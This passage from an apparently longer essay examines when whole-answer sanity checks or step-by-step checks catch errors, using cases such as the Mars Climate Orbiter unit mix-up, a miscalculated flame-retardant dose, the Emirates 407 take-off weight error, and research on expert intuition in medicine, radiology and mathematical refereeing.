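The unit error on NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, the standard example of its kind, was a factor of 4.45. A loose Fermi estimate usually misses an error of that size, so a check on the rough size of the answer probably would not have caught it, although people often say a simple sanity check would have.

The spacecraft used flywheels to control which way it pointed. Occasionally it had to fire small thrusters to slow the wheels down, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. For a push of 10 pound-seconds, which is 44.5 newton-seconds, the file would have contained the number 10, and the navigators' software would have read it as 10 newton-seconds, less than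 a quarter of the true figure.

The effect on the spacecraft's course was hard to see. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), it arrived about 170 kilometres lower than planned after a nine-month journey. The estimates of how close it would pass to Mars were as follows:

| Estimate | Lowest altitude on arrival |
|---|---:|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
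| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival, 23 September | as low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the right units | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive down to an altitude of about 80 kilometres. Every estimate the navigators had before arrival was above that limit, so comparing each one with the limit would have revealed no error. The trend was the warning, because the estimate had fallen by half in eight days, when the last correction should have settled it.

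The navigators had noticed something wrong much earlier. Format errors had made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, but within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could see that its numbers understated the effect of the thruster firings. They also estimated the course in three ways, and the method that used only the Doppler shift of the radio signal consistently gave a course closer to Mars than the other two did.

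Several things kept them from finding the cause. The Doppler shift shows only motion along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the push was at right angles to that line, so they could not observe its full size. They had joined the project shortly before launch and did not know the spacecraft well. They learned only long after launch that it calculated the pushes itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The investigation board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

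The organisation also handled the warning badly. The navigators discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, so nobody had to resolve them. One navigator and a team leader were handling the orbiter while the same operations project flew two other missions. Shortly before arrival, people discussed an extra course correction that could have raised the orbit, but they hadn't prepared for one and didn't attempt it. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler, who ran NASA's space science programme, says the problem was the failure of NASA's checks and balances to detect the error, not the error itself.

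On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and they had the cause by 29 September. The same conversation in April might have saved the mission, but people search harder for the cause of a lost spacecraft than for the cause of an odd residual.

The case supports the combined view. Comparisons of whole results showed that something was wrong, and a check of one step, the units in the file, would have located the error. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end against its specification. The process failed because nobody was responsible for looking for the cause when a comparison showed a discrepancy.

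### The black-plastic paper and a factor of ten

An error of a factor of ten should be easier to catch. In 2024 Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder published a paper in *Chemosphere* about flame retardants in black plastic household goods, some of them made from recycled electronics. They estimated that a person using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of a retardant called BDE-209. They compared this with the official US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. McGill University's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* explains that a reference dose is unlikely to carry any health risk.

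For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, the sum is

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000, which made the estimated intake 83% of that dose, and it described the intake as approaching the limit. With the right figure, the intake was 8% of the dose. Newspapers and magazines were already telling readers to throw out their spatulas when Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, corrected the sum and said that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion.

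A reader can catch this error without knowing any chemistry, because the dose for a 60-kilogram person has to be 60 times the dose for one kilogram, and 42,000 is only six times 7,000. We can only guess why the referees missed it, but there are some plausible reasons. The leading digits are right, so the product looks familiar. Hardly anyone has a feeling for nanograms, and neither 42 nor 420 millionths of a gram sounds absurd. The comparison was also a side issue in a paper about which products contained the chemicals, so referees may have spent their time on the laboratory methods. The wrong number also made the finding more alarming, which fitted the paper's message.

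If that is roughly right, an order-of-magnitude check generally needs a second number. The referees could not have spotted the error from the size of 42,000 alone. They needed to compare it with the 7,000 and do the multiplication, which makes checking the whole answer the same calculation as checking the step. USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that researchers quickly showed that an AI model could have spotted the error in seconds. But the error was already known by then, so their result doesn't show how many correct sums such a model would flag.

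The paper contained another error that a rough sense of size was much less likely to catch. In September 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder wrote in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* that they had misinterpreted the intake formula. Their corrected calculation multiplies a concentration of 250,000 nanograms per gram by a transfer rate of 11.7% and a factor of 0.27, which gives about 7,900 nanograms a day instead of 34,700. The original figure was too high by a factor of 4.4, by coincidence almost the same as the error in the Mars data. With both corrections, the intake is about 2% of the reference dose.

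The second correction followed a complaint from someone who had closely read the paper and its supplementary tables. That reader argues in *A Failed Quest* that the authors reported the average for all 20 products they analysed in detail, including toys and hair accessories, rather than the median for kitchen utensils, as they claimed. The authors deny this. The arithmetic seems to support the critic, because putting the average concentration for all 20 products into the same formula gives about 34,600. Nobody could have found this discrepancy by looking only at the final figure.

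The same reader objects to the headline that 85% of the products analysed contained flame retardants. The arithmetic is correct, since 17 of 20 is 85%. But the researchers started with 203 products and chose the 20 with the most bromine, an element that all these retardants contain. The 17 products are 8.4% of the whole collection. The researchers reply that they described the screening in the paper and that it was meant to focus on the products most likely to be contaminated. Each figure is a defensible answer to a different question, but many people who read the headline wanted to know about the spatula in their own kitchen.

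The two numerical errors happened to reinforce each other. The intake was 4.4 times too high and the reference dose ten times too low, so the ratio between them was wrong by a factor of 44. If the reference dose had been ten times too high instead, the errors would have partly cancelled, leaving the ratio wrong by a factor of only 2.3, and the paper's conclusion would have looked much more reasonable. Cancelling errors are therefore harder to find by checking the whole answer. They don't affect a check of each step, since each error is still the same size.

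### Errors by kind

No study described here ran both kinds of check on the same set of errors, as a proper test of the combined view would require. There is good evidence that step checks miss many omissions and wrong plans, and that whole-answer checks miss bad proofs of true claims. There is much less evidence on whether a whole-answer check would have caught what the inspectors missed. The table therefore mixes counts, single cases and plain reasoning.

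| Kind of error | Which check finds it | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale, by ten times or more | Whole-answer check, if there is a second figure to compare | The gap is larger than the uncertainty of a fair estimate | Arithmetic of estimates; the utensils paper, where referees still missed it |
| Wrong units | Step check wherever data change hands; whole-answer check for large factors such as 1,000 | Many conversion factors are too small for a rough estimate to expose | Mars Climate Orbiter |
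| Omission | Whole-answer check if the missing item is large; otherwise a comparison with a list of what should be there | There is no line to inspect | Allwood's students caught no skipped steps; but 58% of Anderson's inspectors saw a variable missing from a formula |
| Wrong question | Whole-answer check against the original question | Every step can be correct | The 85% headline; single cases only |
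| Small slip | Step check | The answer stays plausible | Inspectors found nearly 90% of simple slips in short formulas, fewer in long ones |
| Cancelling errors | Step check, or separate checks of the parts | The total is right or nearly right | Reasoning only |
| Flawed proof of a true claim | Step check; sometimes a test of whether the argument also proves something false | The conclusion passes any test of its truth | Kempe's proof; 17 of the 28 faulty papers in Bergman's reviews had no incorrect result |

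## When an expert's sense that something is wrong can be trusted

An auditor who has estimated what a company's wage bill should be can point to the gap between that estimate and the reported figure. Experts often object without such a specific discrepancy, because an answer bothers them before they can list the reasons. This judgment of the whole might be a skill that the expert has never put into words, or it might be only a feeling. The expert can't tell which by introspection, since a trained perception and a lucky guess feel much the same. An outsider can ask how the expert could have learned to be right or, better, count how many real errors the expert has flagged and how many false alarms the expert has raised.

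### Klein's recognition account

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire crew commanders make decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them and came up with a plan by remembering similar fires. They then imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. The same experience helped them notice when a house was likely to collapse.

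*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In their research on chess, Simon and a colleague estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. On this view, a cue in the situation brings knowledge to mind from memory, and the person may be aware of the knowledge but not of the cue. That would explain how experts can be right without being able to say why.

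Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed them in detail about particular cases and drew up a list of the signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became a training course. The nurses' sense that something was wrong therefore rested on signs that other people could learn and check. But interviews about remembered cases can't show how often the nurses had worried about a healthy baby.

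### Regular cues and honest feedback

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgment, learned to distrust such feelings as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of understanding did not weaken.

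Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The first is that the environment has stable links between signs someone could in principle identify and what happens next. There are probably signs before a burning building collapses, but the public gets no such warning before a share price changes, because traders who spotted a reliable sign would already have moved the price. The signs don't have to guarantee the outcome. Poker players can learn which bets are good even though they lose many of them.

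The second condition is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Reviewers can have a milder version of this problem. If colleagues drop every plan that seems wrong to a reviewer, the reviewer never learns which of those plans would have worked.

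This kind of skill is also narrow. Auditors can be good at judging "hard" figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to the limits of their skill because it depends largely on how consistent the information is, so a little weak evidence that all points the same way can make someone very sure.

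Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. They distinguish this perception of the case from judging which of one's own intuitions are correct, which even experts seem to do badly. So an expert's "I have never seen one like this" probably deserves more weight than "I am certain this is wrong".

This position is now fairly standard. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus that expertise in judgment exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. The conditions are easier to state than to apply, though. Nobody knew in advance that long-term political forecasting would fail the first one, and Philip Tetlock needed some fifteen years of research to show that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The reasoning also risks being circular if the main evidence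 that a field has regular cues is that its experts do well. The conditions therefore seem more useful for deciding whom not to trust than for showing that a particular expert is reliable.

### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case against expert intuition in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as success at college or violent behaviour. The formulas did better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, and the results were only slightly more favourable to the clinicians. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

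An experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the same scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it gave each scale the same weight every time.

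Kahneman and Klein argue that most of the studies comparing clinicians with formulas were done where the cues were weak. A formula can gain a little accuracy from weak cues by using them consistently, which people find very hard. The studies did not show clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had used. Intuition may therefore still be reliable where strong cues exist, but this argument gives little support to an expert whose field has only weak ones.

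Meehl himself allowed an exception, usually called the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one will keep the professor at home, so anyone sensible would overrule the formula.

Experts may see exceptions to a formula where there are none. If a formula gets 80% of its yes-or-no forecasts right, the odds that a given forecast is right are 4 to 1 before considering the expert's opinion. Reversing a forecast improves accuracy only if the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right, so the expert's unease has to be more than four times as common when the forecast is wrong as when it is right. This number, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is the likelihood ratio. If the formula is right 90% of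 the time, the ratio has to exceed nine.

An expert's suspicion can be much less reliable and still justify checking a result again rather than rejecting it, because a false alarm then wastes only some time. In Savoie and Frey's catapult experiment, the engineers who changed one feature at a time looked surprised about twice as often at wrong results as at right ones. Their surprise could be a good reason to check a result again, though it would be a poor reason to throw it out.

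### Doctors' gut feeling about sick children

The clearest count of hits and false alarms comes from family medicine. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed records of 3,890 children whom general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders had seen with a recent illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness looked serious from the history and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling, which the researchers defined as a sense that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Hospital records then showed which children had a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis, that kept them in hospital for at least a day.

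| | All children | Children whose illness did not look serious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of children | 3,890 | 3,369 |
| Serious infections | 21 | 6 |
| Hits | 13 | 2 |
| Misses | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 107 | 44 |
| Hit rate | 62% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Share of gut feelings that were right | 11% | 4% |

The last column matters most here because it measures what the feeling added after an examination had reassured the doctor. Overall, about 1 in 560 of these children had a serious infection. Among those who still made the doctor uneasy, 1 in 23 did. The likelihood ratio of 25.5 is very high for a feeling, but it rests on only six sick children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors felt uneasy about two of the six, and if they had missed one of those two, the hit rate would have halved.

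Even at face value, a ratio of 25 could not justify overruling the examination, because the illness was still mild in 22 of every 23 children who made the doctor uneasy. The feeling was, however, an excellent reason to look again. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend roughly this. They warn that sending every such child to hospital could fill emergency departments, and suggest a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for.

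The feeling had identifiable sources. Doctors were more likely to have it about children who didn't laugh or seemed drowsy, and about those who were breathing differently, had lost weight or had had convulsions. Fever made no difference. One of the strongest influences was a parent who said that this illness was unlike the child's earlier ones. A parent has seen those illnesses and the doctor mostly hasn't, so part of the doctor's intuition was really someone else's comparison with past cases. (The researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother, which may have strengthened this link.)

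Experience did not make the feeling more accurate. Senior doctors had it slightly less often, perhaps because they had learned to check for the same signs in their ordinary examination. Kahneman and Klein's second condition suggests another explanation. Only 1 child in 185 in the study had a serious infection, so doctors get a lot of practice with minor illness but very little feedback about serious infections.

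Doctors also ignored the feeling. They did not refer 9 of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, and in 4 of those cases they had recorded that something felt wrong. One of the four was a one-year-old who was drowsy, could not be consoled and did not laugh. The doctor's working diagnosis was an asthma attack, but the child had pneumonia.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018), 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and similar infections. A gut feeling made the clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital, but it did not predict which children would come back once the researchers had allowed for other factors. The feeling may have added little to the recorded symptoms, or the extra treatment may have stopped some children from getting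 worse. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* (2019) found that the feeling had limited value in predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when it came from trainee paediatricians, which is also consistent with a ratio below 25.

In that study, a sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no such infection. But serious illness was so rare that a doctor in Flanders who felt reassured about every child would have been right 99.5% of the time.

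### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms provide a purer test, because a half-second view leaves no time for an ordinary examination. In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments with 49 breast specialists, who saw each image for half a second. The researchers left out obvious cancers. About half the images in the main set came from women with cancer. After each image, the radiologist rated how normal it was from 0 to 100. In the experiments with whole breasts, the radiologist also clicked on an outline to mark where any abnormality was most likely to be.

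The researchers measured accuracy with a quantity called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of zero. *d*′ is useful because it measures how well someone can tell two kinds of image apart, regardless of how willing they are to call an image abnormal. The right-hand columns below convert *d*′ into percentages for someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

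| What the radiologists saw | *d*′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both breasts of one woman | 1.14 | 72% | 28% |
| Only the breast with cancer | 1.16 | 72% | 28% |
| Only the opposite, healthy-looking breast | 0.59 | 62% | 38% |
| A small patch containing the cancer | 1.47 | 77% | 23% |
| A patch of the same breast away from the cancer | 0.33 | 57% | 43% |
| A patch of the opposite breast | 0.40 | 58% | 42% |

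The radiologists could not locate what they had detected. When they saw both breasts of one woman, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormality. Random clicks would have hit it 18% of the time, and the difference was too small to distinguish from luck. In this experiment, they were no better at locating the abnormality when they felt more confident about a case.

The results for patches suggest that this is because a weak sign of disease runs through the breast tissue, even on the side without a visible cancer. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches gave independent evidence, combining them would multiply *d*′ by the square root of eight, raising it from 0.33–0.40 to about 0.9–1.1, close to the result for a whole breast. The sign lies mostly in the fine texture. Radiologists did almost as well with images that kept only the fine detail (*d*′ = 0.97) as with complete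 ones (1.06), but poorly when only the coarse shapes remained (0.26). The researchers found no evidence that the radiologists were simply judging breast density.

So an expert who says "this one is bad" but cannot point to the place may be reporting real information, and dismissing every objection that lacks a location would discard it. But the information is weak. About 3 in 1,000 women who go for screening have cancer. Among 10,000 women, a half-second verdict with the percentages in the first row would flag 21 or 22 of the 30 cancers, along with some 2,800 healthy women, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Ordinary screening in North America finds 21 to 24 of the 30 and recalls only about 1,000 women. The comparison is rough, since the experiment used subtle cancers, but Evans and colleagues also say that nobody should base a diagnosis on the first glimpse.

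Other experiments have reproduced the basic result. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2018) describes an earlier one in which *d*′ was about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues extended the result to 23 radiologists looking at old mammograms, originally reported as normal, of women who later developed cancer. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), radiologists with unlimited time to form a first impression did about as well as those who had half a second. Untrained people performed at chance in both conditions, so the ability seems to come from training.

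The skill varies from expert to expert, though. Most of the radiologists in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* were inconsistent in their own first impressions, and agreement between radiologists was even lower, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Anyone who plans to rely on one expert's first impression would need to test that expert.

### A take-off weight 100 tonnes too low

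Pilots have long practice and a very regular environment, since the laws of physics fix how fast an aircraft must go to leave the ground. On the night of 20 March 2009 that did not help the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 leaving Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. The first officer meant to type a take-off weight of 362.9 tonnes into a laptop and typed 262.9 instead. The laptop then calculated settings for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. Ballard (2021), in *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*, an account by one of the Australian safety investigators, sets them side by side:

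| | For 262.9 tonnes (used) | For 362.9 tonnes (correct) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed after which the crew can no longer safely stop | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Safe speed for the first climb | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Assumed air temperature, which sets the thrust (higher means less) | 74°C | 43°C |
| "Green dot" speed, which depends mainly on weight | 225 knots | 265 knots |

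The error is harder to see in the speeds than in the weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs grows with the square root of its weight, other things being equal. The true weight was 38% higher than the weight in the laptop, but the correct green dot speed was only 18% higher, and the correct speed for raising the nose was only 11% higher.

The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the captain checked the laptop while a lot was going on in the cockpit. The two pilots skipped a spoken comparison of the weight in the laptop with the weight in the aircraft's own computer. Later the first officer read the weight aloud from the flight plan, where he had copied the wrong figure. He said 326.9, corrected himself to 362.9, and changed the figure on the paper. Because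 he knew the right weight, he assumed the wrong one was a copying error and never questioned the calculation behind it.

The final check tested the answer as a whole and was designed to catch gross errors. The green dot speeds from the laptop and the aircraft's computer should have agreed to within 2 knots, but they differed by 40. The first officer read out 265, and the captain confirmed it although he had 225. The ATSB suggests that the captain may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5. Even a comparison with a clear threshold can fail when the person making it expects the numbers to match.

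The aircraft then accelerated too slowly, and nobody recognised this as a warning. It should have reached 149 knots after 1,710 metres, but it had travelled 2,418 metres by the time it reached 144 knots. The crew had about a minute to notice, from the start of the run to the captain's call to raise the nose. The tail struck the runway, the captain ordered full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennas. It returned safely, but the crew found the wrong weight only while preparing to land.

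To explain why nothing looked wrong, the investigators pointed to distraction and to the effect of expectation on simple comparisons of numbers. Another of their findings, listed on Aviation Safety Network, bears more closely on Kahneman and Klein's conditions. These crews flew a mixed fleet, which routinely exposed them to large variations in take-off weights and settings. This made it harder to form an expectation of what was reasonable. A speed of 145 knots was strange only for that aircraft with the fuel it carried that night. The slow acceleration was hard to recognise for a similar reason, since no instrument displayed it, no procedure specified what it should be, and darkness hid the usual visual cues.

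The same thing had happened to many other pilots, so carelessness by these two is probably not the whole explanation. The ATSB's study *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* documents 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009 that involved wrong take-off figures. One of the accidents on Ballard's list, in Canada in 2004, killed seven people. The ATSB describes crews' apparent inability to do "reasonableness checks" as a consistent feature of such events. Those cases are all failures, so they don't show how often a crew noticed a strange figure and corrected it. Still, any one pilot rarely encounters a gross error and so has little chance to learn what one looks like.

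The responses relied less on intuition. Ballard reports that Airbus was producing a system to check automatically whether the figures entered were reasonable, and that the airline was working on a take-off performance monitor. The ATSB also asked industry bodies to encourage guidance to help crews form a mental picture of the right weight and speeds.

### How mathematicians read and referee proofs

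Mathematicians say they have a sense of smell for bad arguments, so it matters whether they look at a proof as a whole before reading its lines. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos concluded from interviews that mathematicians often skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded mathematicians' eye movements as they judged short proofs and found no good evidence of an initial skim. The mathematicians tended to look back and forth between neighbouring lines, as if working out how one followed from the other. Weber and Mejia-Ramos disputed the conclusion about skimming. Both sides may be partly right, because people often describe their own habits inaccurately, and a proof of a few lines gives a reader little to skim.

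Mathematicians don't always agree on whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument in undergraduate calculus, and they were substantially divided. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, but most of those who accepted it kept to their judgment even after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. The disagreement seems to reflect different standards more than different abilities to spot errors. It complicates any attempt to measure how reliably experts sense that a proof is wrong, because a hit rate requires agreement about which proofs are bad.

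The evidence for starting from the whole is stronger for referees, who work on much longer texts. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. Many of the editors said they first look for a paper's overall structure, then go to the places where they expect the real difficulty to be, rather than checking line by line. One editor, who had thought about the problem before and knew where earlier attempts had stuck, described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be".

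Some warning signs closely resemble those on Aaronson's list. A result seems too strong, or the methods seem too weak to produce it. A small lemma doesn't fit how the referee thinks the subject works. Sometimes the writing becomes vague where it should be careful. Referees slow down and read every word when they notice these signs, but they pass over steps that seem plausible, and some check well-known authors less closely. One editor admitted checking the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the second part.

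This is a sensible way to use scarce time. The editors estimate that the average job takes eight to ten hours, and most papers get only one referee. But an error in a plausible step gets the least attention, as it does with belief bias. Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they find a gap, a step they can't follow, and ask the author to fill it, which the author can usually do. Nick Katz sent Andrew Wiles many such questions about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

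Sometimes experts doubt a result but never find a specific error. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake. Another mathematician had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they didn't believe it but couldn't say what was wrong. Such doubts might be as well founded as the nurses' worries about their patients, or they might only mean that the result is unfamiliar.

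Mathematics meets the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any field could, but referees get more feedback on their doubts than on their trust. A referee who distrusts a lemma works through it and soon finds out whether the distrust was justified, but may never hear that a lemma they trusted was false. The editors said that mistakes usually come to light later, when someone tries to use the result, and that the person who finds them is often the author. Widely used papers therefore provide fairly good training for a mathematician's sense of what is wrong, but errors in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, so the referee who passed it learns nothing from them.

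## Correct results that looked too good to be true

Specialists sometimes doubt a result for weeks without finding a mistake, and some of these results are correct. Rejecting a correct result wastes the author's work and leaves everyone else believing something false. Accepting every surprising result would be worse, since most are wrong. How far to believe a surprising claim depends on how unlikely it was to begin with and how likely the check is to catch a bad proof.

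### The odds after a check

Suppose that only 1 in 100 claims of some surprising kind is true, so the odds are 1 to 99. When the proof of such a claim passes a check, the odds change as follows:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of sound proofs that pass ÷ share of unsound proofs that pass)

Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. A pass from a referee who passes 90% of sound proofs and 10% of unsound ones multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the chance to only about 8%. A pass from a check that passes 90% of sound proofs but only 0.01% of unsound ones multiplies the starting odds by 9,000, which raises the chance to about 99%.

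| Check that the proof has passed | Odds multiplied by | Chance of truth, starting at 1% | Chance of truth, starting at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One referee | 9 | 8% | 98.8% |
| Four referees who err independently | 6,561 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| The stricter check | 9,000 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative. The row for four referees probably overstates how much they help, because people who inspect the same work tend to miss the same errors. The formula also assumes that every true claim comes with a sound proof. Strictly, it gives the odds that the proof is sound.

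The 1 to 99 odds already include an expert's feeling that a claim is too good to be true. Once the proof has passed the stricter check, the expert can't count that feeling again as a reason to reject it. A new objection, such as a counterexample, is different because it adds evidence.

Of 1,000 such claims, the single referee would pass 9 of the 10 true ones and 99 of the 990 false ones. That leaves 108 claims for a slower, stricter check instead of 1,000. The referee would also reject one true result, which is lost if the rejection is final but only delayed if the paper moves to the back of the queue.

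### Turning a sphere inside out

In the late 1950s Stephen Smale proved that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing or tearing it, as long as the surface may pass through itself. By the usual account, Raoul Bott, who had supervised Smale's doctorate, told him that the result was obviously wrong.

Bott had a good reason, because the same thing is impossible for a circle in the plane. Someone who walks once anticlockwise around a circle makes one full turn to the left, but on the inside-out circle the same walk makes one full turn to the right. A smooth deformation could only change the number of turns gradually, and since that number is always whole, it can't get from 1 to −1.

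A sphere has a similar number, which counts how many times arrows pointing straight out from the surface, one at each point, cover all possible directions. For an ordinary sphere, the number is 1. A natural guess is that it is −1 for an inside-out sphere, which would make Smale's theorem false.

In fact, the inside-out sphere also scores 1. If the sphere is turned inside out so that each point ends up opposite where it started, the piece of surface at the north pole moves to the south pole. Its arrow first pointed away from the centre, which was up, and now points inwards, which is also up. Every other arrow keeps its original direction too.

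Bott's test was sound in principle, because two different numbers would have refuted the theorem. But he expected the wrong value for the second number. An objection this specific is easy to settle, because anyone who doubts it can do the calculation.

Smale's proof didn't show what the motion looked like. Arnold Shapiro and others later worked out explicit versions, and *Scientific American* published drawings by Anthony Phillips in 1966. Patrick Massot, Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash have since checked the theorem in Lean.

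### Kreisel's review

Georg Kreisel's doubt was harder to settle because it was about where a result might lead. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation, such as *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*² + 7, has a solution in whole numbers. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved that no such procedure exists if the unknowns can also be exponents, as in 2<sup>*x*</sup> + *y* = *z*². Robinson had already shown that finding a single polynomial equation in which one unknown grows roughly exponentially with another would be enough to extend this result to ordinary polynomial equations.

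Kreisel, reviewing the paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, thought it probably had little to do with Hilbert's problem. He found the proof elegant but objected that it used no deep facts about numbers. If the approach worked, polynomial equations with a fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree would be enough to express all the others, which he called "not altogether plausible". Both objections resemble signs on Aaronson's list, since the methods looked too weak and the consequence too strong.

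In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers to find the missing equation, so the implausible consequence was true. James Jones later showed that degree 4 and 58 unknowns are enough. Kreisel had correctly worked out what would follow from success, but he was wrong to think it implausible.

The review seems to have done little harm. Robinson kept working on the problem, and Matiyasevich credited her 1969 paper with an idea he needed. But the review could have put off a student looking for a topic without leaving any record of it.

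### The neutrinos that arrived early

In the best-known recent case in physics, suspicion of a surprising result was justified. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. They had gone 730 kilometres through rock, from CERN near Geneva to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

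Relativity, which had passed a century of tests, rules this out. A more direct comparison came from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. The star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison didn't quite refute the result, but it made most physicists very doubtful.

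OPERA's result was six standard deviations above the speed of light. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance would produce a result that high about once in a billion tries. But that figure covers only the errors the physicists had thought of and estimated. The odds that the result was wrong depend on how often a false result gets past a careful team, and unnoticed equipment faults are much more common than one in a billion.

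The team had spent months looking for a mistake before announcing the result. That autumn it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one suspected source of error, and got almost the same answer. But the repeat used the same timing equipment, so it had the same fault.

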